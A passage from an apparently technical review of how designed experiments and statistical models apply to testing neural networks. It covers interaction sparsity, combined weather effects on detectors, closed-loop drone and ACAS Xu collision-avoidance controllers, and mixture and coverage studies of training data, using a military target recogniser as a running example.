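| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

Sentences that broke the second condition still had fairly few strong interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, so the conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary. Cheng and colleagues caution that it is still hard to check strictly whether a real network meets all three. Some tasks clearly break the conditions, such as reporting whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, where every digit matters and no small group of digits helps. Recognising a partly hidden vehicle is much closer to the tasks Ren and colleagues have in mind, because a useful recogniser has to cope with missing parts.

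### One interaction or seven?

Sparsity by this measure doesn't guarantee that a fractional factorial will work. The recogniser in the earlier example fails only when range, depression angle and sun angle are all high. If a, b and c are 1 at the high level and 0 at the low level, its detection probability is

f = 0.95 − 0.8abc

By the masking formula, this function has a single interaction, of order three, and no effects of order one or two. In the −1 and +1 coding of a designed experiment, it has the seven equal effects worked out earlier. The 16-run design gave misleading results for this function even though it is as sparse as possible under the masking formula. A network could therefore consist entirely of a few patterns of the form "these three things together" and still violate effect hierarchy.

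Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use a measure closer to the tester's. Their Fourier coefficient for a set T of n parts is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), summed over every set S of visible parts

This is the coefficient that a full factorial experiment would give, except possibly for its sign, if each part of the input were a factor with two levels, visible and masked.

One method runs the network on randomly masked copies of one input and fits a series of small decision trees to the results, with each tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, and for images with captions, about 200 coefficients predicted the network's output as well as the full set from the trees did. A 300-word review has 300 main effects, 44,850 two-word interactions and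 about 4.5 million three-word interactions, so 200 coefficients are a very small fraction of the possible terms.

Main effects alone were not enough. On average across four datasets, the method reproduced outputs about 15 to 25 per cent more faithfully than a model with only main effects. The datasets included question answering by Llama models with eight billion parameters. On some tasks, the main-effects model stopped improving even when it was given more masked inputs.

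To test for heredity, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients for an input, removed one part at a time from each coefficient's set, and calculated how often the smaller set was also among the largest. If the four largest coefficients are the mean, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three score 1. The last scores one half, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. On 20 samples from the review and captioning tasks, the average was consistently above 80 per cent.

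This is evidence of heredity, but the measure overstates it in two ways. Removing the only factor from a main effect leaves the mean, which is nearly always on the list, so main effects score 1 almost automatically. If 60 per cent of the large coefficients were main effects, the interactions would need to score only 50 per cent for the average to reach 80. The measure also ignores the size of effects. The recogniser's three-condition failure would score 100 per cent because all of its lower-order effects are present, even though its highest-order interaction is as large as its main effects. Testers can use heredity to guess which of several aliased interactions is real, but a high score doesn't justify ignoring three-factor interactions.

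### Do networks prefer the very simple and the very complex?

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, found that image networks encode strong interactions of very low and very high order but weak ones in between, a result that seems to contradict hierarchy. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, reported the same U-shaped pattern in vision transformers, language models and networks for three-dimensional shapes.

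Their "order" means something different, however. They measure the interaction between two parts, i and j, while m other parts are visible as context:

v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Deng and colleagues average the interaction between two parts over contexts S of size m, and m is the order. Suppose that the barrel and tracks together always add 3 to the score, whatever else is visible. This is one interaction of order two under Ren and colleagues' definition, but it is equally strong at every order under Deng and colleagues' definition. A strong high-order result under the latter definition therefore doesn't show that many parts have to act together.

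The dip in the middle is also ambiguous because the researchers average each pair's interaction over contexts before taking the absolute value. With 12 parts, a pair has one possible context of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5. If a network gave every masked image an unrelated random score, a pair's exact average interaction over the 252 contexts would typically be about one sixteenth (1/√252) as large as its interaction in a single context, so even this network would produce a U. The weak averages in the middle may therefore hide strong interactions that change sign from one context to the next. Testers would find such interactions hard to estimate from a few runs, because the sign depends on five other conditions.

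The 2025 paper explains the dip in a similar way. Pairs in medium-sized contexts receive inconsistent signals during training, and the strength of the learning signal falls with the square root of the number of contexts. The theoretical curve closely matches the measured ones, but only when a much smaller "effective" number replaces the actual number of parts.

The pattern also depends on how engineers build and train the network. *MogaNet* (2022) introduced an image network that represents middle-order interactions better, and *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) suggested that training on partly masked images has a similar effect. Deng and colleagues added terms to the training objective that strengthened or weakened interactions of chosen orders. Networks pushed towards low orders coped better with new and deliberately altered images, while those pushed towards high orders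 fitted their training data better. So a tester who finds simple interactions in one network has only weak grounds to expect them in the next, or in the same network after retraining.

### From patches of an image to haze and range

All of these studies mask parts of one input and record the network's score, whereas a tester varies haze, range and camouflage over many scenes and records how often the network is right. Haze alters every patch at once, and no combination of masked patches looks like a hazy photograph. So even if a few interactions between parts of an input explain the network's score, that doesn't imply that a few interactions between test factors explain how often it is right.

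Suppose that haze and distance each lower the recogniser's score by one unit and don't interact. At short range in clear air, the score averages two units above the detection threshold, with a standard deviation of one unit between scenes. The detection rate is Φ(2) = 0.98 in those conditions and Φ(1) = 0.84 with either haze or long range alone. With both, it is Φ(0) = 0.50, whereas adding the separate losses predicts 0.71. The threshold creates a large interaction in the detection rate even though the score has none. Testers can remove this kind of interaction by applying the inverse of Φ to each rate before they fit a model, although rates close to 0 or 1 need many images to convert accurately.

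Conversely, a network may rely on thousands of complicated pixel patterns while its performance drops by the same ten percentage points in haze at every range, because the patterns' effects differ between scenes and average out. Only tests that vary the operating conditions can show which case applies.

### Does one condition dominate?

Two studies of driving suggest that a few conditions account for most of the change in performance. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) measured the distance between a vehicle detector's behaviour on clear days and its behaviour in other conditions. The distance was 1.77 to 2.36 for night-time conditions, but only 0.41 to 0.50 for overcast, rainy and snowy days, which is close to the largest distance between two samples of the same condition (0.44). The type of road mattered too, since city and motorway driving by day were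 1.14 apart. In the earlier weather tests of DETR, night also harmed performance far more than fog did.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that weather and location had comparatively little influence on most detectors, and that an object's distance and apparent size mattered more, especially for cameras. The data came from recorded drives rather than a designed experiment, so the effects of conditions that occurred together are hard to separate. In one of its analyses, wind direction and time of day had the greatest effect on laser-based detectors. Wind direction is unlikely to disturb a laser scanner much, so its apparent effect may come from other differences between recording days.

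It seems plausible that only a few factors have large main effects on these detectors. But the ranking of factors applies only to the conditions in the data, and a road dataset has no camouflage nets, decoys or smoke.

### Predicting three changes from one and two

The surrogate model that Arif and colleagues fitted to five networks addresses a separate question, whether conditions combine simply. They tested the driving detector with changes in position, scale and contrast, and the traffic-sign network with darkening, video transmission errors and blur. With three changes at six levels each, including "none", there is one test with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. Arif and colleagues ran the tests with at most two changes to predict the results of those with three.

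The starting point is a product rule. If a network handles 90 per cent of inputs correctly with one change alone, 80 per cent with another and 70 per cent with a third, and the changes act independently, it should handle 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 per cent correctly with all three. The rule's prediction is too low when the network also makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. The driving detector was right on 82 per cent of unaltered inputs, so for two harmless changes the rule would predict 67 per cent, when the true figure would still be 82. Dividing the product by the original accuracy once for each change after the first corrects this.

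Arif and colleagues don't rely on the rule, because changes often don't act independently. They fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can learn from the two-change tests how pairs interact. Its errors were mostly within 0.1. The largest error they report for a region's average was 0.109, for one network in the region where all three changes were at level 3 or above. The forest was not trained on any tests from that region.

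The forest's predictions for such extreme combinations are suspect because it averages results from its data, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest one there. If a third severe change lowers accuracy further than any pair did, its prediction will be too high under the conditions a weapon's testers would care about most.

Four possible changes give 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 apply two changes or fewer. Predictions from those 171 tests had about as low an average squared error as predictions from tests with up to three changes. Choosing the simplest tests first also gave better predictions than choosing the same number at random. Both results suggest that interactions among three or four changes were usually modest once the model had accounted for pairs. The driving and language networks were easier to predict than the networks for handwritten digits and small photographs,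 even though the digit and photograph networks had ten times as many test inputs.

The method would miss the recogniser's three-condition failure. The detection probability is 0.95 when at most two of the three conditions are high, so the forest would also predict 0.95 when all three are high, where the true value is 0.15. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that effects that do not show up when changes are tested in pairs can mislead their model, and they recommend using a small part of the budget for three-change tests when testers suspect such effects.

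### When single changes are a poor guide

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) show that a network's accuracy on single image alterations can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on combinations. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six alterations: lower contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 sequences of two to six alterations. Accuracy was close to its maximum for each alteration alone, far above chance for two, fairly good for three, and rarely above chance for five or six.

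Each alteration alone had almost no effect compared with the clean image, so a model that added the separate effects would have predicted near-perfect accuracy for all six together. Nearly all the loss came from interactions. A tester who changed one condition at a time would have approved the network. A factorial experiment would have revealed the problem, because it estimates the effect of blur from images that also have other alterations, and the average loss due to blur would have been large. The experiment is harsh, since cameras rarely produce swirled images with inverted colours, and people also find some of the combinations hard to recognise. But the networks had trained on each alteration separately and never on combinations, which could easily happen when a developer collects hazy images and night images separately.

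Weather effects also occur together in real conditions. *WeatherProof* (2024) used pairs of photographs of the same scenes in clear and bad weather, and found that rain with fog, or snow with fog, typically lowered the performance of a pixel-labelling network more than a single weather effect did. This alone is not evidence of an interaction, because two separate losses added together would also be larger than one.

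Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of combined weather in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They edited 7,481 driving images to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels and up to three at a time. They then ran three detectors on all 4,201 resulting settings. A detector passed at a setting if its F1 score, which combines the share of vehicles it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was at least 0.65.

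A Gaussian process fitted to a small share of these results recovered the boundary between passing and failing. It used 8 measurements for one factor, 24 for two and 64 of the 729 for three, with each new measurement chosen to settle the most doubtful cases. Only 23 of its 9,120 pass-or-fail predictions were wrong for settings between the tested levels. The average performance of these detectors under edited weather was therefore regular enough for a surrogate model to learn from about a tenth of the three-factor combinations.

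This supports smoothness more than hierarchy. Apart from an overall trend, Li and colleagues' surrogate assumes a correlation of about 0.87 between neighbouring levels of a factor and almost none between the lowest and highest levels. By Yu and Joseph's argument, a correlation near zero between two levels implies no hierarchy between them. The method succeeded by taking many measurements at nine levels, so a two-level fraction might not have done as well. The method also had trouble with rare failures. In two of 190 three-factor trials, it stopped too early and missed one of the only six or thirteen failing settings for the detector Faster R-CNN.

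The three detectors also responded differently to the weather. With fog at half strength and the lowest light, YOLO11s failed narrowly and the other two passed, although YOLO11s had the best score in clear conditions. When one detector's fitted surface was used to predict whether another would pass, the error rate rose from 1 to 34.5 per cent. Shifting the surface up or down to match the new detector's overall level still left 12 per cent of predictions wrong, because the relative effects of fog and darkness differed between detectors. Testers might reasonably reuse a list of important factors and interactions from an earlier model of a radar, but a new recognition network needs its own screening experiment, even if it does the same job with the same camera.

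## Do networks that control a vehicle or choose actions break the assumptions differently?

A network that controls a vehicle operates in a closed loop, meaning that each of its commands changes its next input. The test response, such as whether a drone reaches its destination, therefore depends on hundreds or thousands of outputs, each influenced by the ones before it.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

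Suppose a drone should follow a straight line and is a distance y to one side of it. In the simplest model, the drone's motion and the network's correction together multiply that distance by a fixed number g at every step:

yₜ₊₁ = g × yₜ, so yₜ = gᵗ × y₀

| Steps | Distance when g = 0.9 | Distance when g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 10 | 35 cm | 2.6 m |
| 25 | 7 cm | 11 m |
| 50 | 5 mm | 117 m |

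With g = 0.9, the drone's starting position hardly matters, but with g = 1.1, testers who can place the drone only to within 10 cm will see final positions up to 12 m either side of the expected one. They would probably record this spread as noise, although it comes entirely from the starting position.

In both cases the final distance is a straight-line function of the starting distance, so growth alone doesn't violate smoothness. Factors that change g cause more trouble. Suppose g is 0.9 in normal conditions, and a heavy payload and a tailwind each add 0.1. After 50 steps, a drone that began 1 m off the line is 5 mm off with neither factor, 1 m off with either one alone and 117 m off with both. Adding the two separate effects would predict 2 m with both. The interaction, calculated as in the haze example, is 57.7 m, almost as large as each main effect (58.7 m). Interpolation also fails.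 When g is halfway between the two extremes, a straight line between them predicts 59 m, but the true distance is 1 m.

Testers can fix much of this by analysing the logarithm of the distance, which is almost linear in g between 0.9 and 1.1. On that scale, the halfway prediction is 0.8 m. The fix works only while g stays constant during a run, but a real drone's g will change once its rudder reaches its limit.

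### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

When an obstacle is on the line, the controller steers away from the obstacle's centre, so the drone's sideways distance grows by 10 per cent per step until it reaches 5 m, where the controller holds it. A small change in position always produces a small change in the next position, so every part of this loop is continuous.

After 50 steps, a drone that started at least 4.3 cm to one side of centre passes the obstacle 5 m to that side, so the outcome changes by 10 m over less than 9 cm of starting positions. With 100 steps, the same change happens over 0.7 mm. Nobody can position a drone that accurately, so testers would see the change as a jump.

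Testers can miss this fork if they use a mission-level score. If the obstacle extends 2 m either side of its centre, the drone hits it only when it starts within 1.7 cm of the centre. If starting positions are normally distributed around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 m, that happens in 1.4 per cent of runs. Testers who score each run as "arrived" or "crashed" will report 98.6 per cent success without learning that the drone takes two different routes. If they average the final positions, they will get zero, which is inside the obstacle.

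The same kind of score can also exaggerate the effect of the fork. If an enemy gun covers the left-hand route, a difference of a few centimetres in starting position determines whether the drone survives, and any factor that nudges it sideways may appear to have a very large effect. Testers can avoid both problems by recording which route the drone took and analysing the routes separately.

Forks come from the task as well as from the network. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the equipment that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, gives an example with intruders at equal distances on either side. Turning left or right could be equally bad, so the system, ACAS X, advises no manoeuvre. If the intruder on the left is farther away, it advises a left turn. ACAS X looks up a score for each manoeuvre in a table and interpolates between entries, so the scores change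 smoothly. But it picks the manoeuvre with the best score, so its advice can jump even without a neural network.

### History as a factor

Two drones in the same place and the same wind may act differently if one of them has just turned left. The controller's earlier commands, or whatever it stores in memory, are therefore factors in the test, along with range and haze. If the controller chooses one of five commands each second, ten seconds of flight have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible histories.

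Designers can make testing much easier by limiting how much memory a controller has. A controller that stores only its last command adds one factor with five levels. A network with several hundred internal memory values adds several hundred factors, and testers may have no direct way to set them in flight. Testers can copy a stored memory into a simulator, but on a test range they have to fly the drone through a sequence of events that produces it. They also have to reset the memory between runs, or the runs will not be independent.

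An ordinary test plan can easily omit a system's earlier decisions. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues ran a designed experiment in which a simulated autonomous vessel searched for another vessel in distress. They varied twelve factors at two levels each, including wind speed, visibility and camera resolution, and counted a run as a success if the searcher detected the other vessel. They looked for main effects and assumed that higher-order interactions were unlikely to matter. This is a reasonable way to screen conditions, but none of the twelve factors described the searcher's earlier decisions, and a score based on detection can't distinguish two successful runs that took different routes.

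Sparrow and colleagues argue that mission-level scores and black-box tests are not enough to verify an autonomous system's decisions. Closed-loop control supports their argument because, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, the action responsible for a failure may come many steps before it. If a car approaches an obstacle too fast, a crash becomes unavoidable while the car is still on clear road. A tester who records only the conditions at impact will attribute the crash to the wrong ones.

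### ACAS Xu, from a table to 45 networks

The most closely studied control networks belong to ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly (1.5° per second) or strongly (3° per second), or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for much existing avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate an early version of the table.

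The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two select one of the 45 networks, which receives the other five. Because the previous advisory is an input, history is an explicit factor with five levels.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked ten properties that the networks should have. It used a mathematical solver that covers every input in a stated region, so showing that a property holds there doesn't require interpolating between test points.

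| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (lower is better) | Held in 41 networks, undecided in 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Held in 1 network, violated in 35 |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both held in 42 networks |
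| 5. With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Held in the 1 network tested |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Undecided in the 1 network tested |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in the 1 network tested |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | Each held in the 1 network tested |

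The developers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) converted the system's five certified tables, one for each previous advisory, into an exact logical form and checked the same kinds of property. Property 5 failed in the tables for a previous "weak right" or "strong right" but held in the other three. Even without a neural network, a result for one previous advisory was a poor guide to the others.

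Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the correct advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was to turn. Some of the disagreement may be due to changes made to the tables after the networks were trained. Still, with a gap this wide, overall accuracy is a misleading response variable. If nine states in ten needed no action, a network that was right in 98 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest would score 94 per cent overall.

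### From single advisories to whole encounters

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because each concerns a single advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and worked backwards, one second at a time, from every state in which the aircraft were dangerously close.

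The search usually took less than a minute to find a case that ended in a collision, and the original networks also failed when Bak and Tran replayed these cases without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to +180°. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause of the collision, and engineers could remove the jump by encoding the direction differently.

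Ordinary random testing would rarely have found these failures. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, with conditions spread evenly over the operating range. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 failures on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they were converging vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major development tests. If one encounter in 88,000 failed, that many encounters would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including even one failure.

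The usual mission-level score for these systems is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 encounters would end in a near collision without the system. If the system prevents 92 of these and causes two new ones, ten occur and the risk ratio is 0.1. The score is correct and useful to an aviation authority, but it does not show the two encounters that would have been safer with the system off.

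### Speed, wind and previous commands

In Bak and Tran's analysis, the result depended on the aircraft's own speed. They proved the rounded version safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million checks and 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. This seems to be because a slower aircraft has less chance of getting out of a fast intruder's way. A tester could reasonably expect the failure rate to change gradually with speed, even though collisions must go from possible to impossible at some particular speed.

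Previous commands mattered just as much for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examined encounters with an intruder in level flight, across the networks' full design range of altitudes and speeds. The networks were safe after two of the eight previous advisories ("do not climb" and "do not descend") and unsafe after the other six. In one failure, the network advised the pilot to climb and then reversed the advice, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later. A test that always began with no previous advisory might seldom reach the six unsafe cases.

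The same paper describes a network trained to steer an airship in varying wind. It performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. Only mathematical verification revealed the weakness. Unlikely inputs matter more for a controller than for an image classifier scored one image at a time. If a dangerous gust has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any second, independently of other seconds, the chance of meeting at least one in an hour's flight is 30 per cent.

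Retraining such a controller to repair a failure can change its behaviour everywhere and make earlier test results obsolete. Kresse and colleagues divide the range of situations into cells and change the controller's action only in the cells that lead to failure. They repaired simulated controllers for cruise control, docking and driving this way. A test run that never entered an altered cell would turn out the same after the repair, so testers could keep its result.

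Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, also correct a network locally. They worked with simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system, ran each network at every point of the original table's grid and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. The best networks needed correction at no more than 3 per cent of points. The network and the stored answers together match the table at every grid point, but this does not guarantee that the advice is right between the points, or that following the table's advice will always prevent a collision.

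### When feedback smooths out a network's mistakes

A closed loop can also perform better than its network's individual outputs suggest. Suppose the drone on the straight line uses a perception network to estimate its sideways distance, and corrects a tenth of the estimate at each step. If eₜ is the network's error, then

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.1(yₜ + eₜ) = 0.9yₜ − 0.1eₜ

A single 10 m error in the estimate pushes the drone only 1 m off course, and 20 steps later 12 cm of that offset remains. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the loop reduces the scatter to less than a quarter, and the drone's position settles to a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.23 m. An estimate that flips between frames with tiny changes in the image could therefore still produce a steady flight path, and the drone's performance could vary smoothly with haze even though the network's outputs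 do not.

Feedback doesn't protect against an error that persists. If haze makes every estimate 1 m too high, the drone settles 1 m from the line, because it has no other information about where the line is. Testers therefore need to know how long a network's errors last as well as how large they are, and they can't learn the duration from its accuracy on separate images.

Evidence from collision avoidance supports the more hopeful case, within limits. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained nine small networks to replace a 1.22 GB table of climb and descent advice. The networks chose the same advice as the table 94.9 per cent of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer still proved that encounters with a level intruder would end safely, provided both aircraft kept within stated limits on their movements. Disagreeing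 with the table is harmless when either advisory would work, or when the next one comes in time to correct the first. They also showed how to include pilot delay and sensor error in such a proof. When they relaxed the limits on the aircraft's movements far enough, they could no longer guarantee safety. The later paper that found six unsafe histories studied larger networks for the same job, so showing that one network is safe does not show that another is.

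Engineers can try to prove directly that a loop behaves like the g = 0.9 example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem set about a network that controls a four-rotor drone. The network's designers trained a second function alongside it to measure how far the drone is from its target state. If that measure falls at every step throughout a region, any disturbance that leaves the drone inside the region will die away. The competition's version replaces the drone's physics with a small network that approximates them in two dimensions, so testers would still have to check that the real drone moves as the approximation predicts.

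## What have designed experiments on neural networks found?

Statisticians have run designed experiments on neural networks, and some of the models they fitted predicted new results closely. But several of these experiments varied how engineers train a network, not the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a developer tries several mixtures of tank and truck images as training data for the drone's recogniser. Each mixture produces a new recogniser with different weights, so the results help the developer choose a training set. A tester receives one finished recogniser with fixed weights and needs to know how its detection rate changes with haze and range. That rate could change abruptly with haze even if detection rates changed gradually with the training mixture.

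By 2023, few researchers had used design of experiments to evaluate the quality of AI algorithms, according to the Virginia Tech dissertation *Contributions to the Interface between Experimental Design and Machine Learning* (2023). Much of this work takes place at Virginia Tech.

### Changing the mix of training data

In *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) varied the proportions of three classes in the training data. They used two genetic datasets and two algorithms, a convolutional neural network (a type often used for images) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

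A tester can vary range and camouflage independently, but not the three class proportions, because they must add up to one. Statisticians call this a mixture experiment, because the ingredients of a recipe have the same constraint. Lian and colleagues chose seven mixtures. One had equal thirds, three had 98 per cent of a single class, and three had two classes at 49.5 per cent each. Combining these with the two algorithms and two datasets gave 28 settings, and they ran each three times. They repeated the experiment with three kinds of test data: equal classes, the same mix as the training data, and a reversed mix in which the most common training classes became rare.

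Their main response was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random member of a class a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. They averaged it over the three classes and fitted

y = Σ βⱼxⱼ + Σ βⱼₖxⱼxₖ + Σ γᵢⱼzᵢxⱼ + δz₁z₂ + ε

Here the x terms are the class proportions, z₁ is the algorithm and z₂ is the dataset. The model has 13 coefficients and leaves out interactions of three or more factors.

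Equal proportions generally gave the best results, and XGBoost usually beat the neural network. Many interactions between the class proportions and the algorithm were significant. The published coefficients give these predictions for the neural network on one of the datasets:

| Training data | Test data with equal classes | Test data with the same mix | Test data with a reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
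| Equal thirds | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 98% class 3 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

With equal thirds in training, "equal classes" and "the same mix" describe the same test, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.83 gives a rough idea of the predictions' error. The bottom row varies much more, from 1.00 to 0.74, although the training mixture is the same. That matters to a military tester because the mix of targets in the field is an operating condition. The model also predicts that this network would do better on equal classes after training on 98 per cent class 3 than after training on equal thirds, contrary to the general finding. XGBoost's predicted advantage on the same dataset and test data is 0.13 with equal thirds but disappears with 98 per cent class 3, a change that a model with only main effects could not represent.

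Lian and colleagues recommend such a model for predicting results at new proportions, but they report no check of its predictions at untested mixtures. Their repeated runs would at least have allowed a standard test for lack of fit. The test compares two sources of error:

F = (S_fit/15) / (S_rep/56)

S_rep is the sum of the squared differences between each run and the average for its setting. S_fit is the sum of the squared differences between those averages and the model's predictions, multiplied by three because each average represents three runs. The divisors are the degrees of freedom, which are 15 for S_fit (28 settings minus 13 coefficients) and 56 for S_rep (three runs minus one average at each of 28 settings). If the model is adequate, F should be close to 1. The published standard errors imply that a typical run on equal classes fell about 0.04 from the prediction, but they don't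 show how much of that difference was noise and how much was lack of fit.

### A jump that linear regression missed

In *Do-AIQ*, Lian, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied an algorithm that looks for wrongly labelled images in a training set. The algorithm combines a classifier with a network that compresses and reconstructs each image. They held back some runs to test their statistical model of the algorithm's performance.

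The experiment had 14 factors: ten class proportions, the share of wrong labels, the dataset (handwritten digits or clothing) and two settings of the algorithm. A space-filling design was used to choose 2,000 combinations, and each was run five times, for 10,000 runs in all. Lian and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process and a linear regression to 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest. The table shows the models' typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors.

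| Response | Linear regression | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in classifying images | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy in finding wrong labels | 2.4 | 0.8 |

If Lian and colleagues split individual runs at random, 99.8 per cent of the test runs would share their setting with at least one run in the fitting data. The Gaussian process could then do well mainly by reproducing earlier results rather than by predicting results at new settings.

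For classification accuracy, about 97 per cent of the linear regression's squared error must come from lack of fit, which more runs of the same kind would not have reduced. No model can predict the random part of a new run, so the noise can't be much larger than the Gaussian process's error. The Gaussian process's squared error is only about 3 per cent of the linear regression's.

One likely cause is the ratio of the weight placed on reconstructing images to the weight placed on classifying them during training. For the digits, accuracy in finding wrong labels stayed low while this ratio was below 1, then rose sharply to around 0.93. For clothing, accuracy stayed below 0.76 and then rose to about 0.91. Accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of wrong labels increased, so testing two levels would have been enough to describe that effect, but not the effect of the ratio.

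The ratio ranged from 1/500 to 500, so 1 is halfway along on a logarithmic scale but only 0.2 per cent of the way along on an ordinary scale. Evenly spaced levels on the ordinary scale would have put almost every run above the jump.

Despite the jump, the factors combined fairly simply in one respect, in that the best values of the algorithm's two settings were similar for digits and clothing. The study is good evidence for using planned experiments with a flexible surrogate, but weaker evidence for small experiments, since Lian and colleagues used 2,000 combinations of settings. Every factor concerned the training data or the algorithm, so the results don't show how a finished recogniser would respond to operating conditions.

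### Combinations that are missing from the training data

Training data can also help testers decide which operating conditions to try. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure, now known as set-difference combinatorial coverage, for comparing two datasets. Applied to field and training data, it is

number of combinations in the field data but not in the training data ÷ number of combinations in the field data

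For the drone's recogniser, suppose that there are three kinds of training image and two kinds of field image:

| Data | Range | Haze | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 km | clear | open field |
| Training | 1 km | hazy | village |
| Training | 3 km | clear | village |
| Field | 1 km | clear | village |
| Field | 3 km | hazy | village |

The field images contain six different pairs of conditions. Five also occur in the training images, but 3 km with haze does not, so the measure is 1/6. A tester who checked each factor separately would find no gap, because the training data include both ranges, both haze levels and a village background.

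Cody and colleagues tested the measure on 10,000 rotated images at each angle, using their network trained on upright digits. They counted an image as covered if every pair of its factor levels occurred in the training data.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
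| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The share of test pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy collapsed, although a tester would expect that share to rise as accuracy fell. The share of training pairs missing from the test data rose steadily, but it would make a poor warning sign. If a recogniser trained in clear and hazy weather flew only in clear weather, this share would be high even though the recogniser met nothing new.

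Coverage was more useful for sorting individual images, since the network was less accurate on uncovered images at every angle. But most of its errors were on covered images, about 93 per cent at 15° and 65 per cent at 90°. A test programme that concentrated on missing pairs would have found difficult images but overlooked most of the failures.

The results also depended on the choice of factors and regions. One factor recorded where a second network placed each image on a map that grouped similar images. When Cody and colleagues treated all images in a region as uncovered if any one of them was uncovered, the pattern reversed at the steepest angles. At 75°, accuracy was 17 per cent on covered images and 21 per cent on uncovered ones.

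### Aircraft in California and a choice of better factors

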